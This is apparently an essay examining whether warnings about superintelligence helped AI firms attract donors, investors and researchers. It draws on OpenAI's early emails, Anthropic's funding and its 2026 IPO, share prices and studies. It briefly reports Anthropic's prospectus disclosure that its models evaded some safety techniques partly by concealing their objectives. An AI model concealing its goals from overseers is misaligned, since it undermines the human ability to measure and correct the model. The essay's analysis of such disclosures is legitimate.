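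A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that OpenAI turned to business only after failing to raise enough money from charities concerned with AI risk. The emails don't fit that order very well, because Brockman, Sutskever and Musk had already agreed by mid-July that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, two months before Zilis reported Karnofsky's possible offer. Still, even $100 million would have been small compared with the spending Sutskever had in mind.

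In an email of January 2018, Brockman described what persuaded wealthy people. He wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might really happen within ten years, and that those people were willing to donate and had a "very large appetite" for investing. They responded to a prediction about capability, and he didn't mention fear as a reason for giving. Two months later, Zilis reported that four or five large companies were willing to invest with a cap on their returns, apparently just to get access to the technology.

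Microsoft, the most important of OpenAI's corporate investors, put in $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, testified that Microsoft wanted insight into AI because Google was leaving it behind. He had visited OpenAI and seen a robot that could solve a Rubik's cube, but nothing that matched Microsoft's commercial interests at the time. He said Microsoft invested without expecting a profit. If his account is right, Microsoft was worried about falling behind a competitor, and fear of superintelligence doesn't seem to have influenced its decision.

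In its August 2018 term sheet, OpenAI advised investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Lawyers often warn that an investment may fail, but this warning also implied that OpenAI might succeed so completely that money would no longer matter, which an investor could easily take as a boast. The following March, Altman told Musk that potential investors seemed to like the structure, by which he meant the company's legal form and capped returns. His remark doesn't show that anyone invested because of the warning.

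### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's early money came largely from people who were afraid of AI. Tallinn led the first round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round, of $580 million, in April 2022. About $500 million of that came from his group of companies. He was a prominent donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity. A court later convicted him of stealing from FTX's customers.

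Anthropic had raised $704 million before ChatGPT appeared, mostly from people with a stated interest in preventing an AI catastrophe. That is several times what OpenAI collected as a charity, and it is the strongest evidence that fear affected funding. But these backers invested because Anthropic presented itself as a company that would do safety research, and they wanted that research done, not because a frightening product sounded impressive. Amazon and Google made their large investments from 2023, when they also had cloud computing to sell.

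Sutskever's next company looks at first like an even better example. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and soon afterwards announced Safe Superintelligence, which plans to build only the product it is named after. The company had nothing to sell when it raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, the latter at a reported valuation of $32 billion.

But the first-round investors included Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had published an essay in 2023 comparing people who fear an AI catastrophe to a millenarian cult. His firm presumably invested because Sutskever had helped to start the modern boom in neural networks and had been chief scientist of OpenAI, not because of his fears. In July 2025 OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, which also had no product and didn't present itself as a defence against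 extinction. The two cases suggest that in those years famous researchers from OpenAI could raise billions whether or not they warned about superintelligence.

### What attracted the researchers

When OpenAI started, its founders knew that researchers with the right skills were scarce. Musk told Altman in December 2015 that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent". In their draft opening, they promised to benefit humanity, free from any obligation to make money, and to spread AI widely rather than concentrate it in a few hands. They acknowledged that the pay was low but hoped that the best people would care more about the goal.

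The published announcement mentioned danger, but not in its opening. When the founders discussed names, Musk wanted something that "doesn't sound too ominous". Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing all their research was the right strategy for recruitment, at least in the short term, even though they would have to become less open as they got closer to building AI. These men thought superintelligence might kill everyone and could have told recruits so, but they talked about generosity and open science instead. That is odd if they believed fear was the better advertisement.

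On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, although he thought they were all motivated by the mission. An hour later he reported that the team felt great and that people were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI still raised the founders' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

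Brockman's figures from February 2016 suggest how much people gave up to join OpenAI. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, a member of the founding team, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI gave its founding team $275,000 plus Y Combinator stock worth about $260,000 at the rate Brockman used to convert bonuses into stock. If those figures are comparable, Zaremba gave up more than half of what he could have earned.

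Other candidates were less willing. Andrew Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 at Facebook, nearly accepted, but the pay cut worried him and he stayed at Facebook for several more years. Ian Goodfellow, who earned about $765,000 a year at Google including stock, said money wasn't his main concern but he wanted to be able to buy a house. He joined OpenAI and returned to Google about a year later. When Brockman asked whether to stick to his pay scale, Musk told him to go higher and do "whatever it takes".

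Sacrifices of this size show that something other than salary attracted people, but it needn't have been the mission. Sutskever thought the existing staff were very good, and talented researchers like to work with one another. Musk's fame also helped, though Brockman testified that Musk was "very polarizing" and put off some candidates. Sutskever hesitated before leaving Google, and wrote in a text message that the work would become very stressful with Musk paying for it.

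In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". He said that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, advise governments honestly and support the research community. Fear of catastrophe was part of his reasoning, since he added that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. But three of his four suggestions would appeal to someone who had never worried about extinction. He also said that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" because of pay. He was writing to a donor he hoped would give more, so he had a reason to blame every departure on a shortage of money.

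By March 2019 OpenAI had decided that its mission alone would not attract the staff and money it needed. When it announced its new capped-profit company that month, it said that it needed to offer employees equity, as start-ups do, and that it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and talent. Since then, the mission and financial incentives have mostly favored the same choices.

Josh Achiam's story shows how hard it is to separate concern about safety from financial interest. He testified that at a staff meeting in February 2018 he objected to Musk's plan to build AGI quickly at Tesla, which he thought was obviously unsafe, and that Musk called him a jackass. Amodei, then a colleague, later gave him a golden trophy of a jackass with the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam stayed at OpenAI, and by the time of the trial his stake was worth more than $50 million.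 Either his concern about safety or his shares could have kept him there, and he may not know how much each mattered.

### Who stays, who leaves and who never joins

In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that Anthropic still employed 80% of the staff it had hired about two years earlier, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. Anthropic talks the most about catastrophe, so people who think warnings attract staff could cite these figures as support.

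DeepMind belongs to one of the world's largest companies and kept almost the same share of its staff as Anthropic, so a reputation for caution can't be the only thing that retains people. Anthropic was also growing very quickly in those years, and employees whose shares are multiplying in value have a good reason to stay, whatever they think about the risk of extinction. OpenAI went through unusual turmoil in the same period, including the dismissal and return of its chief executive in November 2023. The figures would be more informative if they separated safety researchers from other engineers.

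Some people join AI firms because they fear superintelligence. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has for years recommended certain jobs at these firms, especially in safety research. The advice makes sense if the firms will build powerful systems anyway and one more careful employee can make those systems a little safer. The obvious objection is that the employee also makes the firm more capable and more respectable. In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked experts whether people who want to reduce the risk should take jobs that advance AI's abilities, and the experts, who answered anonymously, disagreed. So even in the movement that supplied many of the recruits, fear of superintelligence was not a clear reason to join the firms.

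Fear also makes people leave AI firms. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo left that year because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said that it wouldn't take back former employees' vested shares.

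Kokotajlo left the industry and forecast AI's progress from outside it, but Leike within weeks joined Anthropic, the competitor that the Amodeis had started after leaving OpenAI. When a safety-minded researcher moves from one AI firm to another, the industry hasn't lost anyone. The recruits it does lose mostly go uncounted, because a graduate who decides that the work is too dangerous never applies. Counting the people whom fear brought into the firms, but not those it kept out, will therefore exaggerate how much fear helped the firms.

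Some critics suspect that the firms courted safety advocates to avoid the reputation of tobacco companies. A young engineer who might be ashamed to work on a machine that could kill everyone will feel better if respected colleagues share her fears and tell her that the company is trying to be careful. Brockman's email about the moral high ground supports part of this view. He wanted OpenAI to "be perceived" as providing a public good, and he contrasted real safety work with the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions.

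He also wrote, in private, that OpenAI had to be unwilling to destroy the world in a race, which would be odd if safety was only for show. In 2015 the firms had no bad reputation to escape, and OpenAI included safety in its plans before it had a product or much public attention. The suspicion that safety was for show is more plausible as an explanation of why companies kept safety teams later, when they had commercial reasons to hurry. Employing safety researchers for respectability is also risky, because some of them resign and tell newspapers why.

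### Would the firms have existed anyway?

Each of the three older firms first raised comparatively small sums from people worried about superintelligence, and later raised much more from large companies with commercial interests.

| Firm | Early money from people worried about AI | Later money from large companies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | About $5 million from Musk, plus Tallinn's smaller stake | Google's purchase in 2014, reportedly for $400–650 million |
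| OpenAI | $38 million from Musk and $30 million from Open Philanthropy | $3 billion from Microsoft by 2021 |
| Anthropic | Most of $704 million by April 2022 | Up to $4 billion from Amazon, announced in September 2023 |

The early money could still have been decisive, since a start-up that runs out of money in its first year has nothing to offer Google or Microsoft. Few other people would have provided it. Altman has said that when he was looking for colleagues in 2014, "people were afraid to talk to me" because he wanted to start an AGI effort. Fortune (2025) reports that he remembers the subject as "cancelable". Ordinary investors had no reason to risk their reputations on AGI, and those who did were disproportionately people who had read the warnings and believed them.

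If nobody had warned about superintelligence, AI research in general would certainly have continued, and most of the same scientists would probably have worked at Google, Facebook and the universities. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's research group, had around 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk that DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 were around $250 million, more than all the donations OpenAI ever received as a charity. Google researchers also invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without help from OpenAI.

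Without fear of superintelligence, a race between companies founded to build AGI might not have started so soon. Musk and Altman started OpenAI largely because of DeepMind. OpenAI then trained the people who founded Anthropic, and it released ChatGPT in 2022, when Google had comparable chatbots that it hadn't made generally available. Without OpenAI, Google would have had less reason to hurry, and the present boom might have arrived a few years later, though this can't be tested. But Altman was already trying to recruit Sutskever for an AGI effort in 2014, before publishing his own warning, so he might have started a similar lab out of ambition alone.

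Most of the warnings that mattered came from outsiders. Yudkowsky ran a small charity and Bostrom was a university philosopher, and neither had an AI model to sell. A commenter on the LessWrong collection points out that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. The early history supports the claim that a warning can help a firm whatever the speaker intends. It gives much less support to the claim that executives invented the danger to attract money, because they were reading books that already described it.

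The evidence also concerns very few people. Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried provided most of the early money that was demonstrably motivated by fear of superintelligence, and all of them knew the people they were funding or moved in the same circles. Most of their peers considered the idea ridiculous. By contrast, a fund manager who considers buying AI shares in 2026 has used the products, can read the revenue figures, and has heard warnings for years that superintelligence might kill people.

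## Do investors now pay more for firms that warn?

In September 2026, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock-market listing, some of its people said publicly that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, an Axios reporter asked people who analyse or invest in AI companies whether this bothered them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said it didn't, and that the question of whether a company might end civilization doesn't come up in his meetings.

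Mandeep Singh, who runs technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said investors were concentrating on revenue because the companies had grown so fast. Axios then argues that the danger is, if anything, good for sales. If the models are powerful enough to threaten everybody, companies and governments will no longer have a choice about buying AI, because they will need it to defend themselves. Singh also liked the publicity. "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow," he said. A roadshow is the series of meetings at which a company pitches its shares to large investors before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

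The investor Paul Kedrosky said that investors were "all over the map". Some of them worry that talk of doom will lead the White House to take a stake in the company, which would leave less for the other shareholders. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, thought it telling that Anthropic's founder had put a number on the odds of disaster. But he was far less worried about extinction than about an ordinary operational or security failure like that of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after sending out a flawed software update.

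Of these views, only the argument about compulsory spending implies that warnings make investors pay more. That argument is stronger for hacking than for extinction, because no customer can buy private protection against extinction. If extinction never comes up, as Sarma says, investors probably aren't raising their bids because of it, although they may have absorbed the idea that AI is powerful without discussing where they got it. Kedrosky's worried investors would pay less, for the same reason that a state share cut the firm's value in the earlier worked example. The sample is also only four people, and Sarma and Singh analyse companies for a living, so they were describing other people's decisions.

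### The Mythos announcement

The best-known recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from general release. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to some forty other organisations that maintain important software, and promised them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic could have done this because it was worried about the model and wanted to help defenders start quickly, or because it wanted large customers to get used to its most expensive model.

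Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing". He runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had a reason to belittle it. He had also been warning about superintelligence since 2015, and critics had long accused him of marketing through fear.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, then had Mythos attack a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected one.

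The test makes it hard to call the warning empty. It also makes it hard to tell from Mythos whether fear attracts investment, because investors learned at about the same time that the model was frightening and that it worked. Isolating the warning's effect would require a firm that gave a similar warning with no new evidence, or one that published similar results without sounding alarmed.

### Revenue and valuation

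In February, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, when its annualized revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) was $14 billion. Annualized revenue had passed $30 billion by 6 April, before the company announced Mythos, so the announcement can't have produced that growth. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports valuations of $965 billion in May and about $1.5 trillion in November. Revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*.

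| Date | Annualized revenue ($ billion) | Valuation ($ billion) | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 14 | 380 | 27 |
| May 2026 | more than 30 | 965 | 32 at most |
| November 2026, at the offer price | 68 | 1,500 | 22 |

The revenue figure in the May row is from April, and the one in the November row is the third quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Since revenue was growing quickly, both figures are probably too low, which would make the values in the last column too high.

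In May, just after Anthropic said it had a model too dangerous to release, investors paid at most a fifth more for each dollar of its revenue than they had in February, and possibly less. Its valuation had risen two and a half times, but its revenue had at least doubled. By November investors were paying clearly less per dollar of revenue than in February, although Amodei had since published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. Over the nine months the valuation roughly quadrupled while revenue grew nearly fivefold.

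Warnings may still have added to the valuation. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger, because it has less room left to grow, and AI shares had been sliding that autumn. These two effects could have hidden a premium for frightening technology, but revenue alone can account for the rise in valuation.

Warnings might instead have raised Anthropic's revenue, if frightened businesses bought Claude so as not to fall behind, but fear of extinction seems unlikely to have persuaded many of its large customers. Much of the revenue comes from customers who use its models to write software, according to Head Topics, and a company that pays for a coding tool every month can see whether the code works. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early decision to concentrate on business customers. MarketBeat's *Anthropic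 PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with it over the previous twelve months.

### Warnings in the prospectus

On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent American regulators a draft of the filing required before a company sells shares to the public. In the public version, which appeared on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared the concern. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that the company might therefore become less able to measure whether they were safe. Anthropic also said that the whole insurance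 industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and went public in June, used 38 pages out of more than 250. American law requires companies to tell buyers about significant risks, and shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk that the company left out, so lawyers list whatever they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The length of Anthropic's list therefore doesn't necessarily show that the company has unusually many risks or is unusually eager to disclose them.

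Word counts give some support to Ritter's point. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares Anthropic's 69,800 words on risk with the 15,600 in the 2012 filing of Facebook, now Meta. The second-highest count was 50,400, from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, a technology nobody expects to cause human extinction. The length is therefore probably due partly to how lawyers now write these documents, though the content of Anthropic's list is strange.

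The founders' letter in the same document is much closer to an advertisement. The founders wrote that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". They said they had started Anthropic in large part to bring about the benefits and avoid the dangers. They were telling people who were deciding whether to buy shares that AI's danger is a sign of its power and that careful people should build it first. David Hsu of the Wharton School was skeptical, telling CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the technology's abilities could outpace its safety.

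Investor demand was still strong enough for Anthropic to charge $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. It sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the shares began trading at $111.50 on 19 November, which briefly made the company worth around $2 trillion. On the same day, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

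Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though its prospectus warned of possible human extinction. This doesn't show that the warning attracted them, because nobody knows what they would have paid for an identical company with a calmer prospectus. Anthropic also disclosed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue for that period, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Investors bought the shares despite the loss too, and nobody concludes that it attracted them. Anthropic had also been issuing such warnings for years, so investors who had heard them before had little reason to change their bids in either direction.

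Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan gives as a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, raises a similar puzzle. An investor who believed him and counted extinction as a loss should have offered 10% to 25% less than for the same company without the danger. Perhaps investors don't believe him, or they leave extinction out when comparing investments because it would wipe out the others too.

### What the analysts recommended

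Several brokers began covering the company in the days after the listing. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* gives the reasons of three that recommended the shares:

- Canaccord expected AI to take over work that companies now pay people to do, so that it could draw on budgets for labour as well as software.
- Oppenheimer liked Anthropic's leading models, growing business use and improving efficiency, and forecast revenue of $275.1 billion in 2028.
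- Wedbush expected more customers and new sources of revenue.

None of these is a reason to buy shares because the product is dangerous, though Canaccord's comes close. A machine's ability to replace most employees frightens them, but it is also what makes the machine profitable. Warnings about lost jobs may therefore be better advertisements than warnings about extinction, since an employer can imagine the savings on wages.

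In a fourth broker's note, Baird's analysts did mention fear, writing that Anthropic embodies people's boldest dreams and deepest fears, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*. But they also expected 2027 to be a strong year for AI adoption and spending, which is a more conventional reason to recommend a share.

Before the listing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) worried about Anthropic's dependence on a few suppliers of computing power and about who would control the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance its mission against shareholders' returns. PitchBook scored its governance at 8.0 but thought the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5, depending on what PitchBook learned from the filing about the founders' votes and the trust that oversees the mission. PitchBook therefore did consider Anthropic's concern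 for safety, as a possible risk to shareholders' returns.

Investors don't always state their real reasons for buying. A fund manager who bought shares because the technology sounded frightening would be unlikely to say so in a report to clients.

### The first ten days of trading

A listed company has a new share price every day, so we may be able to see how it changes after a warning. On 24 November, nearly four hours before the New York market opened, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). In it, more than two dozen sources said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. That morning Anthropic's shares fell below $83 for the first time.

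The warning may not have hurt the shares, which had already dropped from $97.17 at the end of the first day to $87.64 on the evening before the article. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* attributes the fall to worries about high valuations, the cost of data centres and cheaper competing models that anyone can download. Technology shares in general had also been falling. The night before the article, news came out that Dario and Daniela Amodei had each sold about $280 million of their shares.

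Six days later, Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the start of pre-training for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This time the shares rose, opening about 5% higher that day. A headline from the German news agency dpa, listed in finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026), mentions both the rise and the delay. It would be interesting if investors rewarded a delay, which is better evidence of sincerity than a speech because the company loses time. But MarketBeat classed the delay as neutral news. The good news it listed was revenue growth, a general recovery in AI shares and Anthropic's expected inclusion in an index that many funds copy.

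By 1 December the shares had reached $110.76. That day the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had found a theoretical way to solve mathematics used in encryption, a finding that is impressive and alarming much as Mythos is. But another dpa headline linked the shares' rise to a reassurance that the encryption weaknesses posed no danger. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported that the shares hit a record $122.18 on 3 December, eight days after trading as low as $73.85.

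The share price can rise by two-thirds in just over a week, so almost any theory will fit its movement on some day. Someone could cite 24 November to argue that warnings lower a firm's value, or 30 November to argue that caution raises it.

### Firms that seldom warn

If warnings attract money, firms that seldom give them should have more trouble raising it. Yann LeCun, who has long criticized predictions of AI doom, left Meta to start a company and raised about $1 billion for it in March 2026, the same amount Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised in its first round. Both men were famous scientists with no product to sell. Mistral, a French company whose chief executive dislikes talk of AGI, reached a valuation of €11.7 billion in September 2025. Anthropic was valued many times higher, but it also had stronger models and far more customers, so the difference may not be due to its warnings.

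Larger companies don't fit the theory well either. Axios mentions that Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI in June. Google's chief executive never signed the extinction statement, though the head of its AI laboratory did. Chipmakers have done very well out of AI without warning that chips might kill people. Nvidia's Jensen Huang is known for promoting models that anyone can download, not for predicting catastrophe. When Nvidia brought him back as chief executive on 23 November, AI shares rallied, but Anthropic missed out on the rally.

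SpaceX went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, more than Anthropic's $1.5 trillion at its offer price. But SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, and Musk has warned about AI as loudly as anyone, so this comparison doesn't show whether investors pay more for firms that warn. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) notes that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May put it ahead of OpenAI, which investors had valued at $852 billion in March. Both firms warn about extinction, so something else must explain that difference.

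These examples show that a firm can raise a great deal of money without warning about superintelligence, but not how much more or less it would have raised with warnings. There are only a handful of frontier AI firms, and they differ in their models, revenue and founders' fame, any of which could matter far more to an investor than the chief executive's warnings.

### What research can say about cause

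Investment in AI and talk of extinction have risen together, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and thought ChatGPT explained both increases. They were responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which argued that doomsday talk encourages investment by fueling a race between countries.

They also question whether warnings have to make AI sound all-powerful. One of their examples is a paper about people using AI to create biological weapons, a danger that doesn't depend on a machine that can outwit everybody. An investor who reads such a warning learns that a model knows some biology, but not that it could run a company.

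But they don't test this explanation with data on investors, and ChatGPT alone can't account for the rise in Anthropic's valuation in 2026. A similar explanation still works, though, because each better model attracts more customers and frightens more people.

In *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos-Martins (2024) looked for days when the shares of major American AI-related companies all moved unusually, after removing events that shook every industry at once. The events she identified were acquisitions, product launches, new versions of products, and regulations and policies. Her categories don't include speeches about extinction, which is weak evidence against the view that such speeches influence investors.

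Her measure can't tell a good surprise from a bad one, however. For each share she takes the part of the day's return that her model doesn't explain, divides it by its usual size, squares it and subtracts one:

shock = (unexplained return ÷ its usual size)² − 1

Suppose a share's unexplained return is usually around 2%. If that return is 6% on the day of an announcement, the shock is 3² − 1 = 8. If it is −6%, the shock is also 8. Squaring is sensible for measuring risk, which was her aim, but it means the results can't show whether an event made AI companies more valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no listed shares when she wrote.

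*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looked at American government bonds instead. It measured how bond yields, the returns investors get for lending to the government, changed around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose bonds because a share price reflects beliefs about both a company's profits and the future in general, whereas a government bond has no direct connection with AI.

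Bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. Standard theory predicts that yields will rise if people expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. Either expectation gives people less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher returns.

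In the simplest version of their model, the average release went with either a drop of about 0.05 percentage points in the annual consumption growth that investors expected, or a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or the end of scarcity. Neither drop is what one would expect if new models convinced investors that superintelligence was about to kill or enrich everybody.

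Andrews and Farboodi caution that lower bond yields could have other explanations. If the gains from AI go mostly to rich people, who save a lot, they will buy more bonds and push yields down even while the economy grows faster. AI might also lower yields by improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

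The paper gives fairly good evidence that investors take powerful AI seriously, but not that they respond to warnings, because it uses the dates of releases, which give investors a product to examine. Its results fit best with the idea that investors respond to evidence about what the models can do, which is also the most natural reading of Anthropic's revenue and valuation. The paper doesn't show what happened to the firms' value.

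### How to separate fear from ability

Researchers could test the effect of warnings more directly with an event study, which compares a share's return on certain days with the return one would expect from the rest of the market:

unexpected return = actual return − return predicted from the market

To test whether investors pay more for firms that warn, researchers would collect the dates of public warnings and discard those that came with a new model, test results or financial news. If a warning raises the value of every AI company, comparing Anthropic only with other AI companies will hide the effect, so they would also need to compare it with the whole market.

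The effect of a warning on share prices is hard to detect, mainly because AI shares move so much. Suppose Anthropic's unexpected return is typically about 5% a day, up or down, and a warning adds 1%. Researchers would need about (2.8 × 5 ÷ 1)² = 196 warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. Anthropic had traded for only ten days by 3 December 2026. Researchers could instead study Google or Microsoft, which have traded for decades, but AI is only part of what those companies sell.

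An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could ask several hundred professional investors to value an invented AI company from a description, and pay them for accuracy on some related forecasts so that they take the task seriously. Half the investors, chosen at random, would also read independent test results showing what the company's model can do. Half of each group, again chosen at random, would also read a warning that the technology could cause human extinction.

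If investors treat danger as a sign of power, the warning should raise their estimates mainly when they have no test results, since with results they can already see how powerful the model is. If they think fear creates customers, the warning should raise their sales forecasts even when they have the results. If they mostly expect the government to step in, it should lower their estimates in both cases. Some participants should read the warning from the company's chief executive and others from a scientist with no stake in the company, because campaigners can give the scientist's kind of warning.

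## Are the warnings a sales strategy, and does the answer matter?

An experiment of that kind could show whether warnings work as advertisements, but not whether executives intend them that way. People arguing about motive have to rely on what the executives said, when they said it and what they lost by saying it.

Some people who reject the sales theory have no obvious loyalty to the firms. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely says that AI poses existential risks and that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power.

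### The case against a sales motive

The worry about superintelligence is older than the firms. Yudkowsky was writing about it before DeepMind was founded, and Altman was repeating it before OpenAI was. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the idea that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. He conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. That concession matters because the age of the worry shows only that executives didn't invent it, and they could still use it to sell their products.

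Scientists with no AI company to promote share the worry. Smith (2026) reports in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* that about a third of some 800 published AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 10% or more. If the belief is that common in the field, we don't need a special explanation when a chief executive expresses it. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball objects that journalists defer too readily to people who make the technology, and that the industry has set the terms of the debate. But he is objecting to the belief, and he accepts that the tech giants now seem to hold it.

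Other heads of large technology companies have, like Nadella, played the danger down. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has perhaps gained more from the AI boom than anyone, compared the technology to a microwave oven in 2023 and said he had never worried about it. Executives might say such things in public whatever they thought, so a private conversation is better evidence. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. He evidently thought the warnings were bad for business, at least for an established company.

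### Altman's change of tone

Altman sounded less frightened as OpenAI needed more money, whereas one might expect the opposite if fear helped it raise funds. In 2015 he said publicly that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Smith quotes a *New Yorker* profile from the following year in which Altman listed the guns, gold and gas masks he kept in case of disasters, including an AI that attacked people. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023. By November he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" and predicting the best world ever. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he didn't mention extinction and named only one drawback, upheaval in the labour market. When Fox News asked him at about that time whether AI might take over, he said things didn't seem to be heading that way.

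He may have changed his mind after ChatGPT mostly did what people asked. A less flattering explanation is that talk of extinction helped him win over Musk and some researchers in 2015, then became a nuisance once OpenAI had to deal with customers, lawyers and legislators. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, suggests another explanation in a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish. He says many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, but admit their fears in private.

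Fear did not help OpenAI in 2024 under any of these explanations, so they all count against the theory that fear sells to everybody. They also make Altman's public statements a poor guide to what he believes. He once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, and has since said only that it is "big enough to take seriously".

Amodei also softened his message for a while. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on how good life with AI could become, partly in answer to people who called him a doomer. If that reputation was selling Claude, his attempt to change it needs explaining.

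### September 2026

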